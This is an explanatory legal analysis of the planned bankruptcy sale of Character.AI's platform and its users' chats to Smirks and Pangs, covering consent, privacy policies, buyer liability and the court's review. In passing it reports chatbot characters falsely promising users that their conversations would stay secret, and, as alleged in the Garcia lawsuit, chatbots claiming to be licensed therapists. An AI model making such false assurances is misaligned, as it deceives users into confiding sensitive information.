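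According to Terms.Law, Character.AI's existing privacy policy already allows the company to train models on users' data, tailor advertising and draw inferences about people. A buyer could do the same without changing the policy.

Finally, the buyer could sell the chats, either with the whole platform or as a separate dataset. The states object that the November agreement did not prevent this. For users, selling copies would be worse than selling the platform, because each new owner would have its own copy, which users could not remove by deleting their Character.AI accounts.

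## What users were told and whether they consented

In its privacy policy, Character.AI reserved the right to disclose information when it sold its assets. But elsewhere on its website it wrote that it did not sell personal information for money, and some of its chatbots promised complete secrecy. The company, the US Trustee and the states disagree about whether people who used the service on those terms agreed to a sale of their chats.

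### The privacy policy and the notices

ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded the main clause in May 2026. The clause allows Character.AI to "disclose certain information" while negotiating or closing a merger, a financing, a "sale of company assets" or another company's purchase of all or part of the business.

A Section 363 sale is a sale of company assets, so the clause seems to fit, but how much it lets the company hand over is less clear. "Certain information" could mean every chat, or only the figures a bidder needs before making an offer. "Disclose" also does not clearly describe giving someone a database to keep. The mention of a closing helps the company's case, because by then the buyer has finished its inspection and is collecting what it bought.

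The clause does not mention bankruptcy. Many companies list it among the exceptions to their privacy promises, according to Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in Correio Braziliense's *Como estouro de bolha da IA pode revelar os nossos segredos* (2026). The omission probably makes little legal difference, but mentioning bankruptcy would have given users a better idea of how their chats might end up for sale.

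On a page titled "Your Privacy Choices", the company wrote that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", according to Crowell & Moring. The same page had a link for opting out of the "sale" of personal information, probably because of advertising. California's privacy law can treat an exchange of personal information for a benefit other than money as a sale, and ConductAtlas records a clause that lets Character.AI disclose personal information to advertising and analytics providers.

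A privacy lawyer would notice the qualification "for monetary consideration", but most other people would probably remember "we do not sell". Athrappully reports that the company left out the qualification in its FAQ and wrote "we do not sell your personal information".

If the notice was about advertising, the company can argue that it described everyday business, not a sale of the whole platform. But the qualification about monetary consideration works against the company, because Smirks and Pangs is paying $24.7 million in cash and user data is part of what it is buying.

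If the transfer to Smirks and Pangs is a sale of personal information, the company should presumably leave out the data of users who had already opted out through the link. Otherwise, their opt-outs make no difference. The company has not said publicly how it will treat these users. According to Crowell & Moring, Judge Shannon ordered the appointment of the privacy ombudsman partly to check the sale against users' opt-outs, so he thinks they may matter.

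Users in the UK and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) got a further notice. They can stop the company from using their chats to train generative AI. According to BAA Atlas' *Does Character.AI train on your data?*, they do this in the app's settings, the opt-out covers only new content, and users elsewhere don't have it.

The US Trustee listed this notice among the things that made the company's position ambiguous. It seems the weakest item on the list, since a choice about training has little to do with who may own the chats. A user in France who switched off training in June could still have her chats transferred to a new owner. EU law doesn't rule out such a transfer, although the buyer would have to keep to the original policy, according to Cotidianul's *Falimentul startup-urilor de inteligență artificială expune datele confidențiale ale utilizatorilor*,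 which summarises a BBC report.

### The blog post of 12 October

On the day it filed for bankruptcy, the company told users in a blog post that their information "continues to be protected under our Privacy Policy". It added that its privacy and security practices were unchanged, as Townhall's *Data Privacy Nightmare* (2026) reports. This was not very reassuring, because the policy allowed the company to disclose chat transcripts, voice recordings, images and videos in connection with a sale, as CBS News pointed out.

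The company also reminded users that they could delete their accounts or export their data. Many seem to have been more worried about losing their chats than about who would get them. Tom's Guide's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy* found Reddit users urging each other to save their histories, including one whose conversations went back about two years. At that point the company had not said whether a buyer would keep existing conversations. If it had told users plainly that a buyer might receive everything they wrote, some might have deleted their accounts instead of just saving their chats.

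### Whether a character can make a promise for the company

The US Trustee also cited messages the chatbots sent to users. One read, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." This was false even before any sale, because Character.AI stored the chats and trained its models on them.

It is harder to say whether the company is responsible for the sentence. No employee wrote or approved it. Character.AI is also used largely for fiction, and if a pirate character swore to keep a user's secret, nobody would think the company had agreed to keep it.

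On the other hand, the company built the product, ran it and earned money from it. Courts and tribunals have not always let businesses avoid responsibility for what their chatbots say. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave the passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. But Air Canada used its chatbot to answer questions for the airline, whereas a Character.AI character plays a part that another user may have written.

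The closest ruling on Character.AI itself came in May 2025, in the lawsuit Megan Garcia brought after her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let all but one of the claims go ahead, according to *May 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Dinçer, 2025). Dinçer works for the Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the case. The surviving claims included allegations that the company had engaged in deceptive practices, because its chatbots insisted they were licensed mental health professionals, and that it had unjustly enriched itself by keeping the boy's data.

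The judge did not decide that the company had deceived anyone, because at that stage a court normally assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether the law could provide a remedy. The argument, which was not about privacy promises, remains credible but untested because Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits with several families in early 2026.

The answer should probably depend on the character. A promise of confidentiality from a "therapist" is more misleading than one from a pirate, because real therapists have a duty to keep secrets. The disclaimer beside one such character doesn't help much, because a user can know she is talking to software and still believe that nobody else will get the conversation.

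The states also complain that the chatbots' assurances contradicted the company's own policy and terms of service. This is good evidence that the product misled people, but it complicates the states' other argument because it suggests that the written policy did allow the company to share chats. The states can reply that a policy may allow some sharing without allowing a sale.

### Whether this is a sale of data

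The company responded that the deal "is not a sale of user data to a data buyer", as quoted by Engadget. It says Smirks and Pangs is buying the platform to run it, and that the data goes with it so that users can still get into their accounts.

This argument has some merit. When a dentist sells her practice, most patients would be annoyed if their records didn't stay with it. Similarly, a user who has spent a year building a story with a character wants the character to remember it. Crowell & Moring also think that a sale to a company in the same line of business may be easier to defend than a sale to an unrelated data buyer, but Smirks and Pangs has not yet operated any business.

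But the company denies only that it is selling data "to a data buyer", which leaves open that it is selling data to someone else. Its explanation also covers only part of the November list, since nobody needs the company's advertising data or training datasets to log in. And it is hard to see why the buyer needs the chats of people who left years ago, unless it expects many of them to come back.

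According to Crowell & Moring, the US Trustee objected that users who accepted the terms had no warning that the company would sell their conversations, including very intimate ones. The policy allows disclosure, but the Trustee does not read that as permission to sell. The states go further and say that the company promised not to sell. In *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, Constantin (2026) reports that they contrast its "we do not sell" notice with the planned auction.

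The Trustee has an easier case to make than the states because it only needs to show that the company's statements were unclear. The states need to persuade Judge Shannon that the notice was a promise covering the sale of the whole business. *Watchdog Seeks Privacy Guardian In Character.AI Ch. 11 Sale* (Geoghegan, 2026) reported on 28 October that the Trustee's office wanted an ombudsman to review the sale, and the judge later agreed.

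The Trustee seems to be right that users had no clear warning that a buyer could receive their chats. Character.AI can fairly reply that its policy had a clause about asset sales, and that a specific clause normally counts for more than a general statement on another page. But courts often read unclear standard terms against the company that wrote them, and Character.AI could easily have written "if we sell the business, the buyer will receive your chats". The lack of a clear warning doesn't necessarily make the sale unlawful, because the statutory test depends on whether the company's policy prohibited the transfer, and a vague policy may not have prohibited it.

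### What each form of consent would mean

The company's case for consent starts at sign-up, when new users tick a box to accept terms of use that give it sweeping rights over the content of their chats, according to Futurism's *Did Google Test an Experimental AI on Kids, With Tragic Results?*. When the company changes its privacy policy, it treats anyone who keeps using the service as having agreed to the new version. ConductAtlas' *Policy Change Notification* rates this a medium-severity concern.

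Such terms are common in this industry. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), an analysis of the policies of romantic AI platforms, found that companies often treat intimate disclosures as data they can reuse, with broad permission to store, analyse and train models on them.

A ticked box is poor evidence of what a user wanted to happen to her secrets, because she ticks it before she has written anything and can't know what she will confide two years later. Character.AI offered users a therapist chatbot, although it told them in its policy that the service does not require sensitive personal information, according to Terms.Law.

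Someone who stopped using the app in 2024 did not accept the July 2026 policy by continuing to use it. The bankruptcy test is based on the policy in force when the company filed, even if that person never agreed to it.

Children's consent is weaker still. In *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, Madeline Pendley, a lawyer who has worked with families suing the games platform Roblox, tells Giella that "no child can meaningfully consent to this." Leaving out the under-18 accounts removes much of this problem, but it may not help a 19-year-old who ticked the box at 15.

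The company could instead write to all its users and give them, say, 30 days to object. Under this opt-out approach, the buyer would also get the data of users who didn't reply. An opt-in would transfer only the data of users who agreed. For ordinary sales of personal information, California lets a business sell an adult's data unless the adult opts out, but users aged 13 to 15 must opt in first. Jam City, a maker of mobile games, paid $1.4 million to settle claims that it had broken both rules, according to Mondaq's *Developer Of Mobile Gaming Apps Pays $1.4 Million To Settle CCPA Claims*.

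The choice greatly affects the number of accounts, because most people ignore such messages. The table starts from the 18.9 million US accounts with a stated adult age. It assumes that 45% of the 12 million monthly users are American, the highest share consistent with the download figures, which gives 5.4 million active US users. The response rates are guesses meant only to show the scale.

| Form of consent | Assumed response | US accounts transferred |
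|---|---|---|
| Accepting the policy at sign-up | Everyone counts as agreeing | 18.9 million |
| Notice with a chance to opt out | 5% of all account holders object | 18.0 million |
| Opt-in when users next log in | 80% of active users agree | 4.3 million |
| Opt-in by email | 10% of all account holders agree | 1.9 million |

How much an opt-in would lower the price depends on what the buyer is paying for. If the whole $24.7 million were for active users, an opt-in at login that kept 80% of them would lower the price to about $19.8 million. If it were all for stored accounts, the price would fall to about $5.6 million. Both estimates overstate the fall, because some of the money is for the brand and the models, which can be sold without users' consent.

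When a privacy ombudsman recommended an opt-in for the customers of Borders, the bankrupt bookseller, the buyer replied that it would destroy the value of the deal. Character.AI could get consent more easily. Former Borders customers had little reason to answer an email, but users who want to keep talking to a favourite character will log in, and the company can ask them then. If it is right that the transfer benefits users, most active users should say yes. An opt-in would mainly lose accounts that nobody uses, which should matter little to a buyer that only wants to run a chat service.

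The delay is a stronger objection to a 30-day pause. At its old rate of loss, the company would lose an amount equal to about a third of the cash price in that time, though the loss would probably be smaller now. The judge could instead let the sale close on time, but the sale order would have to require the buyer to keep each person's old chats locked until that person agrees.

### What notice users have had and whether they can still delete

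There has been little public notice of this sale. After the blog post of 12 October, the company posted the court-approved transaction notice on its blog. It chose Smirks and Pangs only four days before the general deadline for objections, 18 November, so users who wanted to know the buyer before objecting had very little time.

Nobody appears to have reported an email or in-app message telling users that their chats were part of a sale, though the company may have sent some. Bankruptcy courts usually require notice to known creditors, but most users aren't creditors because the company doesn't owe them anything. The company collects email addresses, so it could try to reach people who have stopped using the app and have no reason to read its blog.

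As of 5 December, users can still delete their accounts through the app or the website, and doing so is safer before the sale closes. In October, the states asked the court to make any buyer offer users a way to delete their data, according to UA.News' *40 US state AGs demand Character.AI data protections*. Giella quotes their later objection that the buyer would have "no obligation to comply" with deletion requests under the November agreement.

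Even a request made now may come too late, because California generally gives companies 45 days to respond, and the sale is expected to close before then. The company may respond much faster, but few of its own staff are left to handle requests.

A user who deletes her account loses her characters as well as her chats. She can download her conversations first, but Tom's Guide warns that she may not be able to import them into another chatbot. The company has not announced a way for users to keep their accounts while withholding their old chats from the buyer, though many would probably choose that option. The judge could require it as a condition of the sale.

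## What binds the buyer after closing

If the states are right about the November agreement, it lets Smirks and Pangs do almost anything with the chats. The Oregon Attorney General argues that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour users' requests to opt out or delete their data. It could also pass the data to a related company or a new owner, or sell copies, without telling users, the states or the court. According to Infobae's *Character.AI podría vender los chats privados de 21 millones de usuarios* (2026), the complaint extends to choices that users made before the sale. The contract would therefore give no extra protection to users who had already opted out.

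The states are probably right about the contract. But a buyer also has to obey the law, keep its own promises and follow the judge's order. These obligations protect some users much better than others.

### What the agreement contains

The agreement deals with privacy mostly through statements by the seller. Exame reports that in clause 5.7, Character Technologies states that it obtained the necessary consents, including parental consent where the law requires it, and that it has records to prove this. The company also states that these consents and its privacy policies allow the buyer to keep processing the data for the same purposes and in the same way as before, as long as the buyer obeys the law.

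As Exame describes the clause, the seller uses "the same purposes" to describe the permissions that come with the data. Smirks and Pangs does not appear to promise to stay within them, although the phrase sounds like a limit on the buyer, which would contradict the states. If the seller's description turned out to be wrong, the buyer would have the complaint, because it had paid for data it couldn't lawfully use. Users normally couldn't sue over it because they are not parties to the agreement. In bankruptcy sales, the seller's statements also usually expire at the closing, since little of the company is left to sue.

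If Smirks and Pangs used the chats for a new purpose, a state could still cite the clause as evidence that the buyer knew the old permissions covered only the old purposes. The buyer would also receive the records of users' privacy preferences and deletion requests, so it could not easily claim that it didn't know who had opted out.

The company has not said publicly whether the winning bid changes any of this. Its announcement, as Engadget reports it, covers the under-18 accounts and the plan to keep the platform running, but not the old privacy policy, opt-outs or deletion requests. Because 42 attorneys general were complaining about these gaps, the company would have had good reason to announce that it had closed them. The November terms on adults' data are therefore probably still in place.

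### Why an asset buyer does not inherit the seller's promises

A promise normally binds only the person or company that made it. Smirks and Pangs is buying assets, not shares, so it owes users only what it agrees to take over and whatever the law imposes on it directly.

Under exceptions known as successor liability, courts outside bankruptcy can hold a buyer responsible for the seller's liabilities if the deal is really a merger, if the parties arranged it to cheat creditors, or if the new company is just the old one under another name. Smirks and Pangs would keep the Character.AI brand, app and characters, so users might well think they were dealing with the same company. But courts usually look for the same owners too, and Character.AI has told the court that Smirks and Pangs has no ties to the company.

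In a Section 363 sale, a buyer can remove even this risk by taking the assets free and clear. The judge can approve that if at least one of five conditions holds, which Jones Day's *New Jersey District Court* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sets out:

- The law outside bankruptcy allows a sale free of the other party's interest.
- The other party consents.
- The interest is a lien, and the price is higher than the total of all liens on the property.
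- There is a genuine dispute about the interest.
- A court could make the other party accept money instead.

The Bankruptcy Code does not define "interest". A lien counts, and most courts also include claims that would otherwise follow the property to its new owner. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Judge Shannon, took this broad view in a 2003 case about the sale of Trans World Airlines. It held that the buyer could take the airline's assets free of employees' discrimination claims and of travel vouchers the airline had issued to settle earlier claims.

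This precedent is useful to Smirks and Pangs because the vouchers, like a privacy promise, were promises of a future service, and the buyer in that case did not have to honour them. However, the court could put a price on a free flight, which is much harder to do for a promise not to sell a user's talks with a "therapist".

The buyer might also take on some promises by choice. Character Technologies gets its rights over users' chats from its terms of use, and Smirks and Pangs may want those rights. In bankruptcy, a buyer that takes over a contract generally has to accept its duties along with its benefits. If Smirks and Pangs took over the terms of use, the states could argue that the privacy policy is part of that contract. Crowell & Moring call a company's privacy policy "a real contractual representation", but courts have disagreed about whether such policies are contracts.

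The asset-sale clause in Character.AI's policy, as Crowell & Moring quote it, doesn't promise users that the same terms will apply to their information under a new owner. The genetic-testing company 23andMe had that promise in its policy when it went bankrupt.

### What the Bowflex ruling settles

On 30 July 2026, a federal district court in New Jersey ruled on how much protection a buyer gets. Bowflex, a maker of home fitness equipment, had filed for bankruptcy in March 2024 and sold its assets to its stalking horse bidder, Johnson Health Tech. More than a year after the closing, Johnson recalled some Bowflex dumbbells because their weight plates could come off during exercise. Customers who had bought their dumbbells before the closing sued Johnson for financial losses.

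Johnson had agreed to take on few liabilities other than those that arose after the closing. The sale order also barred people from suing Johnson over older product claims, including ones nobody knew about yet. The bankruptcy court therefore ordered the customers to drop their lawsuits, and the district court agreed, according to Mondaq's *District Court Affirms that a Well-Drafted Sale Order and Adequate Notice Can*.

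The New Jersey ruling does not bind Judge Shannon, but it follows the same broad reading as the airline case, which does bind him. If a man sues Smirks and Pangs because Character.AI misled him about privacy in 2024, and the sale order has wording like Johnson's, he will probably lose and have to seek payment from the estate.

It is less clear that the ruling would protect Smirks and Pangs if it sold his chats in 2027. Johnson had not sold the customers their dumbbells, but Smirks and Pangs would itself have decided, after the closing, to sell the chats. A buyer is normally responsible for its own conduct.

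A 2025 ruling in a privacy case against General Motors shows how a court can separate a buyer's own misconduct from the seller's. The old General Motors sold its business to a new company in 2009, under an order that protected the new company from claims against the old one. In 2024 Texas sued the new company for collecting and selling drivers' data without telling them, starting in 2011. To get a higher penalty, Texas also cited misconduct by the old company. The bankruptcy court in New York ordered Texas to remove those allegations because they would have made the buyer pay for what the seller did, as White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Orders Texas to Strike Allegations In State Data Privacy Suit* explains. But the sale order did not stop Texas from suing the new company over its own use of drivers' data.

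By the same reasoning, a state could sue Smirks and Pangs for how it uses the chats, but couldn't ask for a bigger penalty because Character.AI had behaved badly. The hardest question here is what happens when the buyer breaks a promise the seller made, and neither case resolves it. The buyer can say that it never promised anything, but the user can reply that she wrote the messages only because of the promise, and that the buyer knew about the promise when it bought them.

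Bowflex also differs because the dumbbell customers wanted money, and bankruptcy deals with money claims by giving each creditor a share of what is left. A user who wants her chats deleted isn't asking for a share. The federal appeals court in New York has held, in a passage Jones Day quotes, that a sale can cut off successor claims that arise from a "right to payment". A request for deletion doesn't easily fit that description. Smirks and Pangs could answer that a court can award money for a broken privacy promise, which would make the user's claim more like the travel vouchers.

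The Bowflex customers also lost because they had received enough notice of the sale. A company must send written notice to creditors it knows about, but a published notice is usually enough for others. Bowflex had published notices in three newspapers. More than 330 customers had complained about the dumbbells before the sale, but the court had no record of what the complaints were about, so it did not treat the group suing Johnson as known creditors.

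A user who asked Character.AI in November to delete her data is in a better position. The company has her request and probably her email address. If she has a claim at all, it would be hard to call her an unknown claimant, and a post on the company's blog may not be enough notice to extinguish the claim. Smirks and Pangs therefore has a selfish reason to want every user to get an email before the closing.

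### The Federal Trade Commission and changed promises

Smirks and Pangs will need its own privacy policy to run the service. If it copies Character.AI's, it will have to keep the promises in that policy. If it writes a looser policy, it will have to decide whether to apply the new rules to old chats or only to new ones.

The Federal Trade Commission has long objected to companies that apply a looser policy to data they already hold. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the reading programme Hooked on Phonics. Gateway had promised not to share customers' personal information, then changed its policy and rented out information it had collected under the old one. The commission treated this as an unfair practice. But Gateway had made the promise itself rather than taking it on by buying another business.

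In 2025 the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to the US Trustee in the 23andMe case that any purchaser should be bound by the company's existing privacy policies, according to New Hampshire Bar News (2026). The letter did not start an enforcement action, but it suggests that the commission might accuse a buyer that dropped the old safeguards of unfair or deceptive conduct.

Unfairness seems a better argument than deception if Smirks and Pangs said nothing to users, because it depends on the harm to users and whether they could have avoided it. Someone who left the service in 2024 and never heard about the sale could have done little to avoid that harm. Deception would be much easier to prove if the new owner had told users, under the familiar Character.AI name, that nothing had changed.

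The commission can't help users quickly, though. It would have to learn what the buyer had done, investigate and bring a case, and by then the buyer might have sold the chats to several other companies. Users cannot sue under the Federal Trade Commission Act themselves.

### State privacy laws

Some users have a legal right to have their data deleted, even if the contract lets the buyer ignore deletion requests, as the states complain. About 20 states have general privacy laws that let people ask a company to delete their data, and a buyer covered by the law has to comply. A Californian could send Smirks and Pangs a new request on the day it took over.

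California's law also requires a buyer that acquires personal information in a bankruptcy to notify people before using or sharing it in a way that is materially inconsistent with the promises made when it was collected. The notice must be prominent enough that people can easily exercise their choices. This rule is one of the best protections Californian users have, but it depends on them to read the notice and act.

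A free and clear order is unlikely to remove such duties. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset*, a law firm's guide to AI bankruptcies, warns that a Section 363 sale may not override California or EU privacy law. Any company holding the same data would have these duties, regardless of Character.AI's past conduct. Crowell & Moring also advises that a buyer may need people's active consent before it uses their information for a new purpose.

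A user in a state without a general privacy law may have no right to make a new request. Users in other states can make one only if they know the buyer exists, and most people with abandoned accounts probably don't.

### The chatbot laws that start on 1 January 2027

Character.AI's restrictions on teenagers are voluntary, and a new owner could reverse them, as Alaska's acting attorney general points out in Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*. The new owner might be tempted to, because teenagers used the service heavily before the company barred them from its chatbots.

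According to the Oregon Attorney General, chatbot safety laws take effect in California, Colorado, Connecticut and New York on 1 January 2027, one day after the expected closing. The states argue that Character.AI's service already appears to break their older laws against unfair and deceptive practices and would also break the new ones.

New York's law bars companies from offering "unsafe AI companion features" to minors. The law lists 12 kinds, according to the National Law Review, including replies that suggest the chatbot is human, flatter the user, or encourage self-harm or secrecy. The Character.AI "therapist" that promised a user to keep everything between them might break the rule on secrecy if it made the same promise to a 15-year-old in New York.

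The law also bars a companion's operator from using a minor's health or personal information that it got more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. If a girl tells a character on Monday that she has stopped eating, the character may not bring it up on Tuesday. This prevents a company from using her illness to keep her talking, but it also prevents a character meant to support her from following up on a serious problem.

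Smirks and Pangs would have to apply this rule to any minors it failed to identify, not just to those who gave their real age. To help identify minors, the law requires operators to offer more than one way to check a user's age. Operators can use the information from these checks only to determine age, and must delete it immediately afterwards.

New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation. At that rate, 988 violations would cost $24.7 million, the amount of cash Smirks and Pangs is paying. The number of New York minors with false ages on their accounts could easily be higher than 988. If 6% of the estimated 5.4 million active US users live in New York, roughly the state's share of the population, and one in twenty of those is a minor with a false age, there would be about 16,000. A court might not count one violation per minor, but a buyer that read the law before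 the auction should have worried about these accounts.

The attorney general can also ask a court to order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithms trained on it. The Federal Trade Commission has obtained similar orders under its own powers. Besides the Kurbo case, Jones cites the FTC's order against Everalbum, a photo app company that had to destroy the models and algorithms it built with users' biometric information. Losing a model could be worse for Smirks and Pangs than a fine, because the company might have to take characters offline until it had a replacement.

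It is less certain that New York could use this power on chats from before 2027. The law was not yet in force when the company collected chats in 2024, so collecting them did not violate it. The state would probably have to show that the company broke some other law in obtaining them, or that the buyer did something unlawful with them after 1 January 2027.

The closing date matters little to the buyer, which has to follow the new laws from 1 January however long it has owned the platform. It matters more to the seller. If the judge approved the sale on 8 December and did not waive the 14-day hold, the parties could close from 22 December. Geoghegan reported that the states and the ombudsman requested a week's delay, which would move this to 29 December. Any further delay could leave the seller, which is bankrupt and has hardly any staff, trying to comply with four new laws.

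None of this does much to protect the adults whose chats are included in the sale. New York's limit on memory, for instance, covers only minors. An adult who told a character about her eating disorder in 2025 would have to rely on the general privacy laws, the Federal Trade Commission or the judge.

### What the sale order could add

The judge can fill many of these gaps by writing conditions into the sale order. Such conditions would protect users in every state, even those without a privacy law, and nobody would have to prove that the buyer had inherited the old promises. In the 23andMe case, the buyer agreed to keep the old privacy policy, according to a case summary on Midpage, a legal research site. Privacy Daily's *More States Signal Their Approval of 23andMe Sale* (2025) reported that Delaware dropped its opposition after the parties added stronger privacy terms to the proposed order,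 although the state still thought the sale might violate its laws.

Bankruptcy courts can enforce their sale orders long after a sale closes. Johnson used its order more than a year after the closing, and in 2025 General Motors used an order from 2009. Both were buyers protecting themselves, but a state could also go back to court if Smirks and Pangs broke a condition that protected users.

A condition that only required the buyer to adopt Character.AI's old policy would be fairly weak. That policy permits model training, tailored advertising and disclosure in another asset sale, and its owner can rewrite it. A useful order would have to stop the buyer from loosening the rules for old chats without users' consent, and bind anyone who bought the chats later.

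### One user's requests, with and without a sale order

Suppose a woman in California has spent two years talking to a "therapist" character. On 20 November she reads about the states' objection. She uses the company's link to opt out of the sale of her personal information and asks the company to delete her account and chats.

If the company deletes all her data before the closing, Smirks and Pangs gets none of it. But California's 45-day limit gives the company until 4 January to act on her request. If it hasn't acted by 31 December, her chats won't be covered by clause 5.7(e) of the November agreement, which excludes data already due for deletion. The chats can then go to the buyer, perhaps with a record of her request.

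Under the contract alone, Smirks and Pangs does not have to finish the deletion or honour her opt-out. She can send it new requests under California law. If she asks for deletion again on 1 January, the buyer has until 15 February and can extend that by 45 days, to 1 April. In the meantime, it might train a model on her chats, and deleting her account would not remove what the model had learned. She would also have to know to ask again, and if she thinks her November request settled the matter, she may never find out that someone else has her chats.

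If the sale order required the buyer to adopt the old policy and honour the choices users have already made, she would not have to do anything after 20 November. Her chats might still move on 31 December, but her opt-out would move with them, and the buyer would have to delete everything by the original deadline of 4 January. If it didn't, California could ask Judge Shannon to enforce the order.

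The wording about existing choices matters because an order that adopted the policy without mentioning earlier requests would let Smirks and Pangs argue that it had to honour only new ones. The judge could avoid the problem more simply by requiring Character Technologies to process every pending deletion request before the closing, or to exclude those accounts from the transfer. The buyer would lose very little, since people who have asked to delete their accounts are unlikely to be customers in January.

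## How the bankruptcy court reviews the transfer

Before Judge Shannon can attach conditions to a sale, he has to decide whether the Bankruptcy Code lets Character Technologies transfer users' data. Section 363(b)(1) generally allows a sale like this one after notice and a hearing. In 2005 Congress added an exception for personal information, but the exception protects only the customers of companies that promised not to transfer that information. Under this section, a bankrupt company that never made such a promise can sell its customer list like any other asset.

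### Whether the policy prohibited a transfer

The exception applies if the debtor, when offering a product or service, disclosed to individuals "a policy prohibiting the transfer of personally identifiable information" to anyone not affiliated with the debtor. The policy must also have been in effect on the day the bankruptcy began.

Smirks and Pangs almost certainly counts as an outsider. Under the Bankruptcy Code, two companies are affiliates mainly when one owns at least 20% of the other's voting shares, or when a third party owns that much of both. Character Technologies has told the court that it has no ties to the buyer.

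The company filed on 12 October 2026, so the policy of 1 July 2026 applies. The US Trustee complained that the company made the July update while "actively seeking to sell its assets" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). It asked the company to account for the earlier versions and explain how it told users about changes. The worry is that a company heading for bankruptcy could delete an inconvenient promise the day before it files and escape the exception.

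There is little sign that this happened here. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a version dated 27 August 2025 already allowed the company to "disclose certain information" in connection with a sale of its assets. The July version uses the same phrase.

Which documents count as "a policy" is less clear. The Code does not require a document titled "privacy policy", so the states can reasonably rely on the web pages where the company wrote that it did not sell personal information. The chatbots' promises fit the term less well. One chatbot, according to Smalley, answered a question about privacy with "I won't share anything from our conversation unless you give the okay." That promise is closer to a ban on transfers than anything in the written policy, but a character improvised it, and a policy is normally a rule that a company adopts for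 everybody.

The main dispute is over the word "prohibiting". The company says its policy permits the sale, the US Trustee calls the policy ambiguous, and the states treat "we do not sell" as a promise.

The company probably has a slightly better argument on the wording, because an unclear policy doesn't obviously prohibit anything. This reading gives companies a bad incentive, because a vaguer policy protects them more. If the judge instead read the unclear terms against the company, "we do not sell" would count as a prohibition, and the clause about asset sales might not be clear enough to override it.

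### What the sale needs under each reading

If the policy did prohibit transfers, the company could still sell the data in two ways. It could show that this sale is consistent with the policy, for instance because the policy makes an exception for a sale of the business. Otherwise it would need the judge's approval under a stricter test, which requires a consumer privacy ombudsman, notice and a hearing. The judge must then consider the facts, circumstances and conditions of the sale, and find that "no showing was made" that the sale would violate nonbankruptcy law.

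| How the judge reads the policy | What section 363(b)(1) requires for the data |
|---|---|
| It did not prohibit transfers to outsiders | Ordinary approval, as for any other asset |
| It prohibited them, but allowed them in a sale of the business | Ordinary approval, and a finding that the sale is consistent with the policy |
| It prohibited this transfer | An ombudsman, notice, a hearing, and no showing that the sale would break other laws |

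Under the "no showing" wording, the judge does not have to find that the sale is lawful. He can approve it if nobody argues that it breaks the law, which makes the stricter test rather weak in a small bankruptcy that no regulator is watching. Here 42 attorneys general have objected, so the judge would have to decide whether their arguments amount to a showing, a term the Code doesn't define. A state presumably has a good chance if it can identify a contract term that conflicts with a statute, and a weaker case if it only fears what the buyer might do later.

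Character Technologies therefore has a strong reason to argue that its policy never prohibited the transfer. If the judge agrees, the states can still argue that the sale violates other law, but section 363(b)(1) would not bar the judge from approving it on that ground.

The judge could also avoid interpreting the policy. Because an ombudsman is already in place, he could apply the stricter test without deciding whether the law required it. His order would then be safe from an appeal claiming that he had misread the policy. But he would have to answer the states' legal arguments, which is a drawback for the company.

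### Whether a chat is personally identifiable information

The exception covers only personally identifiable information, which section 101(41A) defines with a list suited to a mail-order catalogue. It starts with six items:

- a person's first name or initial and last name
- a home address
- an email or other electronic address
- a telephone number for reaching the person at home
- a social security number
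- a credit card number

These six items count only if the person gave them to the debtor to get a product or service for personal, family or household purposes. When connected with one of the six, a birth date or birthplace also counts, as does any other information about an identified individual that, if disclosed, "will result in contacting or identifying" that person.

Even if the chats don't qualify as personally identifiable information, the sale includes some in Character.AI's account records. The US Trustee's objection lists names, email addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth and payment information, according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed* (2026). Smirks and Pangs will need at least the email addresses so that people can log in.

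Whether the chats count depends on the last part of the definition. Suppose a woman signed up with her email address and later told a character that she has bulimia. On a narrow reading, the definition covers her email address but not her bulimia, because knowing about the illness would not help anybody find her. On a broad reading, it also covers the chat, because the chat is part of a record about an identified person, and whoever receives the record will know whose illness it is.

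The broad reading makes more sense when the email address and the chats move together, as they would here. But "will result in" is a strict standard, which favours the narrow reading. The definition would be even harder to apply to chats without names or email addresses, because the Code requires more than a possibility that someone could work out who wrote them.

If the woman typed her own name and street address into a chat, they would probably count, since chatting is the service she signed up for. Her sister's name and address would not, because the sister never gave Character.AI anything. This section gives little or no protection to friends and relatives whose secrets are in the chats.

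The US Trustee seems to accept that the definition has gaps. Its objection lists personally identifiable information separately from "other sensitive personal information" and personal information about minors, and it wanted an ombudsman to review all three. Because of these gaps, the Code protects a user's home phone number more clearly than her account of a suicide attempt. However, the judge's general power over the sale lets him restrict the transfer of chats whether or not they fit the definition.

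### What the ombudsman does

When a sale needs the stricter test, section 332 requires the judge to order the US Trustee to appoint an ombudsman at least seven days before the hearing. The ombudsman must be "disinterested", which roughly means having no financial stake in the case. She can speak at the hearing and must give the judge information to help him weigh the sale. That information may cover the company's privacy policy, the privacy consumers would lose or gain, other costs and benefits to them, and alternatives that would reduce the harm.

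To judge losses and gains, the ombudsman has to compare the sale with what would happen without it. If the service closed and the company securely deleted everything, users would have more privacy but lose their characters. If the chats instead stayed on the servers of a bankrupt company with almost no staff, the sale might be safer, provided the buyer had decent security. The company hasn't said which would happen, so the ombudsman should ask.

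Section 332 gives the consumer privacy ombudsman a right to be heard, but the judge does not have to follow her advice. Still, a neutral expert's objection is awkward to dismiss, especially for a judge who expects an appeal.

The estate pays her fees once the court approves them, according to Crowell & Moring, so the creditors bear the cost of protecting the users. Some families suing the company could receive a smaller share of the sale money as a result, though they may also want the review more than anyone.

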